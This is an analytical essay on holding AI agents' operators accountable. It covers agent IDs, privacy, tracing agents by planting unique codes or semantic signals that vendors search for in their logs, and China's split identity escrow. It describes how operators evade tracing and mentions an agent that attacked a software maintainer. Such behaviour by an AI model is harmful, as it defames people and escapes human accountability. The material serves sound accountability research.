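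Such a rule would work best where an agent needs something, such as a bank account or a phone line, from a business that already checks its customers. It would work badly on the town forum, because the rival electrician could run Harbour Watch through an ordinary browser, send no signature or credential, and claim that it is a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that services that deal only with agents can demand an ID first, while those that also deal with other visitors may find this harder.

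The article says its rules would not add identity checks for people acting for themselves. That promise would be hard to keep on a site that can't tell people from agents. If the forum risked paying the electrician's damages for letting in an unregistered agent, it would probably ask everybody, including the former apprentice, to prove they were human. Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and health care. This seems more workable, but it would not cover Harbour Watch.

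Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on what they can do. Such limits would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents. An operator could still lend an ID to someone else's agent, although Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. They also note that someone could pass on whatever an ID had helped them obtain, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

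For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would issue IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. If OpenClaw had obtained an ID by default, many of its users would probably have left that setting on. But MJ Rathbun's operator, who used separate accounts and several model vendors to stay hidden, would have had good reason to turn it off.

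### What an agent's ID reveals about its user

The main privacy objection is that an ID could let websites connect everything a person's agents do. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that advertisers use to track people across the web, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular users. A record of someone's instructions to an agent may also reveal much more about them than a list of the websites they visited. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

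How serious the objection is depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | What the website learns | Who could name the user |
|---|---|---|
| Instance ID (Chan and colleagues) | Which session made the request, and usually which company runs it | The company, from its customer records |
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | An account at an OpenID provider, and what its holder allowed | The provider, if it has checked who the user is |
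| Web Bot Auth | Which company's key signed the request | The company, if it kept logs |
| Privacy Pass | That some customer of the issuer had a token left | Nobody, from the token alone |
| A-corp | Which registered company acted | Whoever may read the ownership records |

Under Web Bot Auth, a large company can sign all its customers' requests with the same key, so the signature reveals little about any one customer. Someone who runs an agent at home and signs with a personal key reveals much more, because every site sees that same key. People who avoid large companies to protect their privacy would therefore be the easiest to track.

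One remedy is to give each site a different identifier for the same user, as World ID does. South and colleagues suggest this for OpenID Connect, but acknowledge that the provider could still see which services an agent visits. They also discuss verifiable credentials, which let an agent show a site only the facts the site needs, without going through a central provider. This helps if the forum only needs to know that somebody authorised the agent to post. But sites can also recognise an agent by its signed credential if it shows the same one everywhere, so the credential has to look different each time. Flanagan similarly points out that a service can check an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

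Arbel and colleagues reply to the privacy objection with a comparison to credit cards. A shop can check that a card is valid, but the bank keeps the link to the customer private unless legal process forces it to disclose more. Elsewhere in the article, though, they write that forming an A-corp would require disclosure of its owner, that changes of ownership would go on public record, and that A-corps would "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". The electrician would need a court order to learn that the former apprentice was behind Harbour Watch under the credit-card version, but could look up the name immediately if there were a public register of owners.

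## Tracing an agent through the model vendor's logs

An operator who registers and signs nothing usually still rents a model, so a vendor's logs link Harbour Watch's *session*, one continuous run of exchanges with the model, to a customer account. But the electrician doesn't know which vendor to ask, and a vendor with thousands of sessions running at once has no quick way to find the right one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron and colleagues, released in May 2026 and since revised) proposes that someone give the agent something distinctive to read, so that the vendor can look for it in its logs.

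### Putting a signal where the agent will read it

Suppose Harbour Watch answers replies to its posts. The electrician complains to the forum, whose abuse team has an arrangement with several model vendors.

1. A moderator replies to Harbour Watch, "We have opened complaint TF-4K9XQ2 about this post. Do you have a receipt?" The last six characters are random.
2. The agent reads the reply at 10:02 and passes it to its model to work out an answer. The forum records the time.
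3. The forum sends the code to each vendor and asks for a search of sessions active between 10:00 and 10:04. The extra minutes allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
4. One vendor finds the code in a session and looks up the account.
5. That vendor can warn the customer, slow the account down or suspend it. It can also give the customer's name to the authorities if they have the legal right to it.

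The forum never sees anyone else's session, and honest operators don't have to register or identify themselves in advance. The search still works if the operator switches between vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, because whichever vendor handled that reply will have the code in its logs.

The agent has to read the signal, which is easy to arrange if it answers messages or phone calls. If it only goes where it chooses, the investigator has to guess where it will go next, such as the next page of a site it is copying, and set up an alert for when it arrives. If the guess is wrong, the vendors find nothing. The investigator can't use a new signal to trace an agent that posts one accusation and never returns to the forum.

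Sometimes the agent has already read a suitable passage. Chocron and colleagues note that any passage will do if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the window. MJ Rathbun apologised after matplotlib's maintainers objected on the pull request, so the logs of one of its vendors probably contained their comments. The AI Security Institute's agent replied to Demir's public warning on GitHub. If Anthropic logged that agent's model calls, a search for the warning might have led to the institute before its staff noticed the attack.

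### Signals carried by meaning

A code is useful only if it reaches the model intact. A phone agent's speech recognition may mistranscribe it, a browsing agent may summarise the page that contains it, and a long-running agent may replace old messages with shorter versions to save space. All of this routinely happens with agents run by careless or honest operators.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals based on meaning, style or structure. For example, someone on the phone to a scam agent might sound angry, ask questions in pairs and keep mentioning the weather. The vendor then runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties, on the sessions in the window.

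A single property, such as an angry caller, is weak evidence because many sessions share it. The investigator therefore draws up a list of properties, picks *k* at random, and works them into the conversation. The vendor then reports every session in which it detects at least *m* of the *k*.

Suppose k is 5, each property appears by chance in 10% of unrelated sessions, and the classifier detects each one in the right session 90% of the time. If the properties occur independently, the chance that a session matches is

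P(match) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, added up for i from m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties from k, and p is 0.1 for an unrelated session and 0.9 for the right one.

| Rule | Right session matches | Unrelated session matches |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| All 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

A stricter rule matches fewer innocent customers but misses the right one more often. Real sessions will produce more false matches than this calculation suggests if the properties tend to occur together, as anger and interrupting probably do. The error rates therefore have to be measured in tests.

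### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested their method on data they assembled themselves, so nobody yet knows how it performs on a vendor's real logs.

The search found every code that reached the model, in both conversations and hacking exercises. On web pages, simple text-extraction programs kept almost all of the visible codes. When a language model extracted the text instead, each of the eight charted kinds of visible code still got through more than 60% of the time.

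For signals carried by meaning, the team ran three sets of tests:

- **Conversations.** A small language model wrote 200,000 twelve-message conversations about everyday requests. The team left about 180,000 unmarked, to measure false matches. In marked conversations, another model rewrote some of the user's messages to show properties from a list of 30.
- **Web pages.** The team drew on 10,000 real English pages for marking and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
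- **Cyber tasks.** An agent tried to break into 15 practice websites. The team measured false matches on 150 unmarked attempts.

| Test | Rule | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
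| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Cyber tasks | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The false-match rates for conversations and web pages come from large samples. The rates for cyber sessions are much rougher, since a single false match among 150 attempts changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, and the team did not correct for this, so some of the classifier's apparent success may come from having more text to analyze.

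A vendor's real logs might produce more false matches, because many customers run agents that do similar work. A classifier that rarely confuses a marked conversation with a chat about recipes may more often confuse it with one of 500 other customer-service calls.

An operator who tries to defeat the method can sometimes greatly lower the recovery rate, but in these tests doing so tended to make the agent worse at its job.

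### Most of the matches are innocent

A low false-match rate can still produce a long list of innocent customers, because nearly every session in the window is unrelated to the harm:

expected wrong candidates = sessions in the window × false-match rate

With 10,000 sessions, the 3-of-5 rule for conversations gives about 150 wrong candidates (10,000 × 0.015). Even if the right session is on the list, a candidate picked at random has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. If the agent doesn't use that vendor, every candidate is wrong. The 6-of-9 rule cuts the wrong candidates to about 20, but misses the right session about one time in five. A large vendor might have a million sessions in the window, which would give 15,000 wrong candidates under the first rule and 2,000 under the second.

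The result is therefore a list to investigate, as Chocron and colleagues describe it. The vendor can shorten the list by checking which of the 150 sessions also produced an accusation about an electrician's deposits, which would probably leave one. A second round of signals would also help. If false matches were independent and the same 10,000 accounts were active both times, about two innocent accounts would match twice under the 3-of-5 rule, and the right account would match twice 93% of the time. But false matches may not be independent, because a customer whose ordinary business involves angry callers may match repeatedly.

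There are about 2.2 billion six-character combinations of letters and digits, so the chance that any of 10,000 unrelated sessions contains a random code like TF-4K9XQ2 by accident is about 1 in 200,000. A false match is more likely to come from someone else who read the code. For example, if a neighbour pasted the forum thread into a chatbot at 10:03, that session would match perfectly.

### Why a watermark does not name the customer

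Some vendors can mark the text their models write, which might seem a simpler way to trace a post. In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Someone with the key counts how many of a text's N words come from the favoured half. If that number is G, the strength of the evidence is

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

In a 200-word post, about 100 words should come from the favoured half by chance. If 140 do, the z-score is about 5.7, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in ten million.

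A watermark in the text is excellent evidence that a particular model wrote the post, but it doesn't identify the customer, because the model favours the same words for every customer. Chocron and colleagues point out that only the vendor's records connect a session to an account, so the vendor needs something to search for in those records. A vendor could in principle give each customer a separate watermark key, but it would then have to keep a table matching keys to customers.

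### Agents with no log, and accounts with the wrong name

The method fails if the operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no vendor has a log. Operators who do this now give up less capability than they once did. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

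Some agents that run on downloadable models can still be traced through logs. The largest of these models need expensive servers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which also have customer accounts. The method works with those companies if they keep logs and agree to search them. But the rival electrician could write a short libel with a much smaller model on a home computer, where no company would log it.

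Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the vendor's customer is the reseller, and investigators have to continue the search there. *TRACE*, a 2026 proposal for watermarking the record of an agent's actions, warns that a reseller can read and edit the logs they would rely on. Within a company, dozens of agents may share one account. Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* notes that the honest answer is then a set of possible actors instead of a name.

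The account may also belong to someone whose password or access key has been stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved the stolen credentials of business customers. The search would then lead to the victim, much as Lin's hypothetical trail led to an 84-year-old woman. It would still be worth doing, because the vendor could cancel the stolen key and stop the agent.

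Stricter identity checks would make false names harder to use. Anthropic asks some users for a government ID and a selfie, which Persona collects and holds. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that the requirement applied only to some capabilities. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that Anthropic had not said how many users would face it. Checking everyone would make more accounts traceable to a person, but would carry the same risk of leaks as South Korea's real-name rule.

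### Which logs exist to search

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses sent through its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep such content by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention. If its safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep that session for up to two years. It may therefore have no logs of an agent that uses an older Claude model.

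Thirty days is a short time to find a lawyer and persuade a judge, so a victim would need a quick way to ask vendors to preserve the relevant logs before anyone decides whether to disclose them.

Many businesses want vendors to keep less data. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 because, it argued, serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts and be invisible in any one of them. Companies with confidential data objected. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from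 its requirement for enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes an arrangement similar to OpenAI's and allows some eligible customers zero retention in the meantime.

These zero-retention arrangements are good for privacy, but they leave the vendor with no content to search. Anyone tracing the agent would have to ask the customer, who may be the operator. That could work with a bank whose agent made a mistake, since the bank has a reputation to protect and a contract with the vendor, but not with a customer who intended the harm. A hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator is less likely to qualify for zero retention, so the vendor is more likely to have logs when the victim has nobody else to ask.

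If customers hold the logs, investigators also need to know that nobody has changed them. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed records of an agent's messages, reasoning and tool use. A signature can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the operator recorded everything truthfully.

### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues would have vendors accept requests from police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and similar organisations acting for victims. The electrician would have to go through one of these organisations. The vendors would verify each requester, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. Someone would review the matches before the vendor acted on them.

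These safeguards matter because a signal can be traced to any agent that reads it, guilty or not. A government could put a code on a dissident website and ask vendors which customers' agents had visited. An abusive partner with a friend on a forum's abuse team could do the same with a page of advice about shelters. Vendors should therefore require evidence that a specific harm occurred and that the signal went to the agent that caused it. Putting a code in a private message to Harbour Watch is much safer than putting it in a public thread.

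The US Supreme Court recently considered a similar search in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a "geofence warrant", a warrant for a company's information about phones near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that the Court held on 29 June that obtaining a user's location history from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the Court did not decide whether the warrant was justified and specific enough.

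A search for a signal also goes through many people's records because of what one of them did. The ruling is about phone locations, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat AI logs, but people tell chatbots things at least as private as where they have been. A vendor that searches its own logs and returns only the matches exposes less than one that hands over everyone's data. But the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it would not normally stop a forum's abuse team from making the same request.

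The required strength of the match should also depend on what the vendor plans to do. It could send a polite warning to 20 customers without much harm to the 19 who had done nothing. Suspending all 20 could shut down 19 innocent businesses, and giving their names to the electrician would be worse. Chocron and colleagues similarly say that the threshold should suit the consequences of a mistake.

They also want vendors to keep requests secret from the operator. This makes sense during the search, when a warning might lead a guilty operator to delete evidence. But if the secrecy continued until the vendor disclosed a name, the former apprentice would lose the chance to object, which *Dendrite* and *Cahill* give to anonymous authors. The vendor could preserve the log, tell the apprentice about the request, and wait for a court to decide.

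## China's identity service for agents, with tracing split between two agencies

A vendor's logs can at best identify a customer account, which may be in a false name. China has built a service that links each agent to a verified person but hides that person's identity from everyone the agent deals with. Two government bodies each hold half of the record needed to reveal the person's name, so the service is a form of identity escrow.

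Yifan He and colleagues describe the service in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper from July 2026. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the service and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, which owns most of that venture, and for two other bodies involved in the service. Outsiders cannot inspect the service, so nearly everything known about how it works comes from people with a stake in it, though they are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

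### How the service works

Suppose that Harbour Watch's operator lives in China and registers the agent, and that the town forum accepts the service's credentials.

1. **Checking the person.** The operator opens the State Information Center's app, which passes them to the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The ministry checks their face and legal identity. It sends the Center only a confirmation and a code, for example R58. The Center always gets the same code for this person, but any other service would get a different one. The operator goes through this check once, however many agents they run.
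2. **Binding the agent.** The operator installs a program from the Center on the machine where the agent runs. The agent has a private key, which stays on that machine, and a matching public key. The Center records the public key under R58 and issues a signed credential showing that a verified person is behind the agent. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
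3. **Calling a service.** When Harbour Watch posts, its software uses the credential to create a new proof for that call. The forum checks the proof and keeps it. The forum learns the agent's address and that somebody verified is behind it, but receives neither the name nor R58.
4. **Tracing.** A legal authority orders the Center to hand over the code for Harbour Watch. It then takes R58 to the ministry and orders it to reveal the name.

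| Who | What they can look up | What they cannot look up alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | R58's name | Which agents R58 runs |
| State Information Center | Harbour Watch's code, and R58's other agents | R58's name |
| The forum | What Harbour Watch did there | The operator's name or code |

The Center holds the agent records and the ministry holds the names, so someone who steals from only one of them can't match agents to names. Only the legal authority combines the two. Helsingius kept both kinds of record in one table at anon.penet.fi.

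The stored proof shows that Harbour Watch called the forum at 10:02, but not necessarily what it wrote. To show what it wrote, the electrician would need the forum's records or a message the agent had signed. He et al. explain that a service could require a proof for each session, call or message. More frequent proofs make better evidence, but also create a more detailed record of what each agent does.

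If Harbour Watch starts helper agents through the same installed program, they share its key, and a trace cannot show which of them wrote the post. The trace would still lead to the same operator, so the shared key is more of a problem for finding out what went wrong than for deciding whom to sue.

### Launch, compulsion and results

He et al. expected the service to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026, but no public report seems to confirm that it did. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that an "agent identity registration and resolution platform" debuted at a conference in Wuzhen on 4 November. The newspaper did not name the operator or mention tracing split between two agencies, so this may be a different system.

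China has several similar projects, but their progress does not show that anyone is using the service He and colleagues describe. Yicai (2026) reported in July that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under a new set of national standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, is testing its own identity network in Beijing and, since 18 September, in Xiamen, according to Xiamen Daily (2026). In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that issues agents with "digital passports" based on the internet's domain-name system, IT168 (2026) reported.

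Registration with the identity service was voluntary when they wrote, and nothing since then seems to have made it compulsory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes the new national standards as "guiding technical documents". In May, three Chinese authorities issued guidelines on agents that propose exploring a registration platform but do not require operators to use one (World Internet Conference, 2026).

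The service could still become hard to avoid. People will probably get a credential if they can't book a train or pay a bill through an agent without one, even though no law requires it. South Korea's real-name rule, by contrast, required users of large websites to identify themselves. Anyone the face check fails to recognise would be shut out.

The July paper contains no measurements of the service in use. It lists questions that He and colleagues intend to answer after the launch, including how many agents caused harm and how many traces authorities ordered. Some answers are government data, which they may publish only as ranges or not at all. They also promise not to treat zero traces as a success, because it could equally mean that hardly anyone had registered.

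### Whether only attribution gives a victim a remedy

He and colleagues distinguish four ways of holding an agent to account: making its actions visible, giving it a reputation to lose, preventing its harmful acts, and attributing its acts to a legal person. They argue that all four are useful, but that only attribution has legal force.

MJ Rathbun's case supports what they say about transparency. Anyone could follow the agent's activity on GitHub for 59 hours, but Shambaugh still had nobody to sue. Visible records can lead to a name, as DseWiki's public logs did, so transparency is a means of attribution, though an unreliable one.

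Suppose an agent sells a customer a $2,000 camera through an online marketplace and never sends it. Its rating collapses, and this loss of reputation warns the next customer but does not repay this one. If the marketplace had held a $2,000 deposit, it could have refunded the customer without knowing who ran the agent. The argument is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out remedies that a company can arrange in advance. A deposit would not help the electrician much, because someone planning to libel a person would not pay that person a deposit first.

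A read-only permission of the kind South and colleagues propose would have kept the resident's muddled digest off the forum, but it doesn't help the electrician once a false post is up.

Attribution would give the electrician someone to sue, which the other three do not do by themselves. A lawsuit against the operator usually requires attribution, but it might not lead to a trial or any money, as Adam Busby's case showed. Some victims can get a remedy without it.

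The service also makes it hard for a victim to start a trace. The forum has no name to give the electrician, who would have to persuade a legal authority to order one. In their paper, He and colleagues defend this as a drawback worth accepting to keep names away from companies. But they also warn that tracing might spread from serious crime to "civil disputes", a form of abuse known as function creep. The electrician's defamation claim would be a civil dispute in many countries. The paper does not settle who qualifies for a trace. If civil claimants don't, the service doesn't give them the legal remedy that justified building it. If they do, many more people will be able to seek names, and the former apprentice will need something like the *Dendrite* test.

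Hiding the operator from the forum weakens the other forms of accountability too. If the forum bans Harbour Watch, the operator can register another agent, and the forum can't tell that the same person has returned. A separate lasting code for each forum, as in World's original design, would let the forum recognise the operator without revealing a name.

Instead, the Center can block a person's code, which disables all of their agents at once. It is supposed to do this only when authorised government agencies formally request it. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked person can appeal. Losing every agent could be worse than losing anonymity for someone who relies on agents for work.

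### Two agencies under one government

The main objection to the service is that the ministry and the Center belong to the same state. A government that can compel both can identify anyone who has registered, and He and colleagues concede that the Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. The two agencies are supposed to require a valid legal order, but nothing in the software stops them from complying with an improper one.

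Such abuse would also be hard to detect. The system does not tell people that an authority has traced them, so the apprentice would have no chance to object beforehand. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but an auditor who combined the two logs to check a whole trace would hold both halves of the record, which the design is meant to prevent. He et al. propose adding an independent oversight body with power to compare the logs, regular reviews of what authorities may trace, and published totals.

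The Center can also see every agent registered under R58. It doesn't know the operator's name, but it could build a profile of what they use agents for, and one order to the ministry would link that profile to a name. Giving each agent a separate code would prevent this, but would make it harder to block all of one person's agents.

He and colleagues summarise the case against their own system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is voluntary, companies never see names, and neither agency can identify anyone on its own. Those protections are useful against a platform that pries or a data thief, but they do much less for someone whose main fear is the government, like the anon.penet.fi user who had criticised a former minister.

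He and colleagues propose that identity escrow is appropriate when the agent's acts have legal consequences, companies pose a greater danger to the operator than the state does, and courts credibly restrain whoever orders traces. Where courts do not, they advise, "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions because they lack the legal expertise, so they have not shown that the service is justified by their own standard.

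### Splitting a key instead of a record

Cryptographers have a stricter way to divide the power to trace, called threshold identity escrow. The agent's record includes the operator's name in encrypted form. The decryption key exists only as shares held by n parties, and at least k of them must cooperate to use it. A threshold scheme can still work if some parties refuse or lose their shares, unlike Chaum's 1981 scheme, which needed every mix to cooperate.

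The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to make the shares in 1979. To let any two of three parties recover a secret number S, choose a random number a and calculate points on a straight line:

f(x) = S + ax

If S is 42 and a is 5, the three shares are f(1) = 47, f(2) = 52 and f(3) = 57. The holders of the first and third shares can see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so S = 47 − 5 = 42. A party with only one share knows one point on the line, and a line through that point can start from any value of S. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about S. They can also let the parties decrypt one name without assembling the key, so a single trace does not expose everyone else.

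The choice of k and n affects both abuse and reliability. Suppose that each party has a 5% chance of giving in to an improper demand, and a 5% chance of being unable to answer a proper one. If the parties behave independently, the chances for one trace are:

| Parties needed | An improper trace succeeds | A proper trace fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
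| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of five parties is better on both counts than requiring both of two, but only if the parties are independent. If one government appoints all five and can dismiss anyone who refuses, the chance of an improper trace may be close to the chance that the government wants one. A paper by He and colleagues makes a similar point, that the parties in a national scheme would in practice be state appointees. A scheme could give shares to a court, a lawyers' association and a body in another country, but a government that wants easy access has little reason to agree.

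They still concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than theirs. Someone who copied all the databases in a threshold scheme would get encrypted names, whereas someone who copied both databases in the Chinese service could match every agent to a person. They did not use a threshold scheme because the ministry's existing identity service already returned an anonymous code, and threshold keys would have required rebuilding that national service. They also argue that a demand to two agencies leaves a visible paper trail. This seems a weak advantage, since the holders of key shares could keep records too.

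### The dispute over key escrow

Governments have proposed split escrow before, for the content of messages. In 1993, the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, much as two agencies in China each hold half of an identity. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could block investigators' access. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the plan.

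Hal Abelson and other security researchers set out the technical case against such schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and again in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that a store of keys attracts attackers, and that building access into secure systems makes them more complicated and so easier to break. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that provided it to one country would find it hard to refuse others.

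He and colleagues think their split answers the worry about a single store, because neither agency's records identify anyone on their own. This holds if only one agency's records are stolen. But R58 stays the same for as long as the operator uses the service, so an attacker who stole the Center's records one year and the ministry's several years later could still match many of them. They claim only a partial answer to the concern about complexity, because the service relies more on separate institutions than on new cryptography. They acknowledge that they have no answer to the concern about precedent.

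The comparison with Clipper is limited because Clipper would have given access to people's conversations, while the Chinese service reveals who was behind an agent whose actions the victim has already seen. A leak of identities would generally expose less than a leak of keys to everybody's calls, but it would expose the one thing that a whistleblower who has published anonymously still keeps secret.

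### The EU wallet, where the user decides

Under a 2024 regulation, EU member states are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. People keep verified credentials on their phones and choose what to show, so they can prove they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth.

This suits the apprentice, who could prove to the forum that they are a real resident of the town and reveal nothing else. It helps the electrician much less, because the rival could do the same. He and colleagues point out that the wallet has no built-in way to identify users who refuse to identify themselves. The wallet was also designed for people and businesses, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions can't stop to ask its user what to reveal each time. Users could set rules in advance, but they would face the problems with written permissions that South and colleagues describe.

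The wallet's privacy also depends partly on law. The regulation forbids credential issuers from tracking, without permission, how people use their credentials. But in the two main technical formats, as He and colleagues explain, the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same every time the user shows it. If a website passed that signature back, the issuer could work out who had visited. Giving each user a batch of single-use credentials would stop two websites from comparing signatures, but the issuer could still recognise its own.

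So neither design rules out tracking by the state. The Chinese service includes a procedure for the authorities to identify people in some cases. The wallet has no such procedure and relies on a legal ban to keep issuers from creating one informally. The wallet is clearly safer for someone who posts criticism of officials, because a government would have to break the rules to track them through it.

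A Chinese credential would not automatically work with a European service, and no agreement yet lets one country's courts trace agents registered in another. He and colleagues expect countries with strong courts to refuse requests from countries without them, which would split agents into separate blocs. If Harbour Watch's operator had registered in China and the electrician lived in Delaware, there would be a reliable record of the operator's name, but the electrician might have no way to get it.

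### Straw owners

Even a trace that works perfectly can lead to the wrong person. The rival electrician could pay a stranger to pass the ministry's face check and register Harbour Watch. The Center's record would be genuine and both agencies would answer correctly, but the name would be the stranger's. He and colleagues call such people "straw principals" and expect a market in them because other real-name systems have produced one. An opinion piece on China.com (2026) raises the same concern, that people may rent out agent identities or resell them in bulk.

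Checking each person only once makes straw owners cheap. If the stranger charges F for the face check and the rival registers N agents, the cost per agent is

F / N

A $100 payment spread across 50 agents comes to $2 each. The operator must still register a key for each agent, but this doesn't require another face check. Repeating the face check for every agent would remove the discount, but it would also burden honest people who run many agents. It also might not end the practice, as Idena's regular tests showed.

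The Center could look for straw owners, since it can see how many agents are registered under one code. But it does not know who is behind each code, so it could not tell whether R58, with 500 agents, is a retired shop assistant, which would be suspicious, or a busy programmer. Giving each person separate codes, which would protect them from profiling, would also hide how many agents each person has.

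Finding a straw owner can still help, because the stranger may know who paid, or have a message or bank transfer that leads to the rival. Making registered owners liable for whatever their agents did would discourage people from selling their names. But it would also affect people who had not sold anything, such as a woman whose abusive partner forced her to pass the face check, or someone whose identity had been stolen. A court would need to hear from the registered person before concluding that they were responsible, and the electrician might have to start a second investigation to find the rival.
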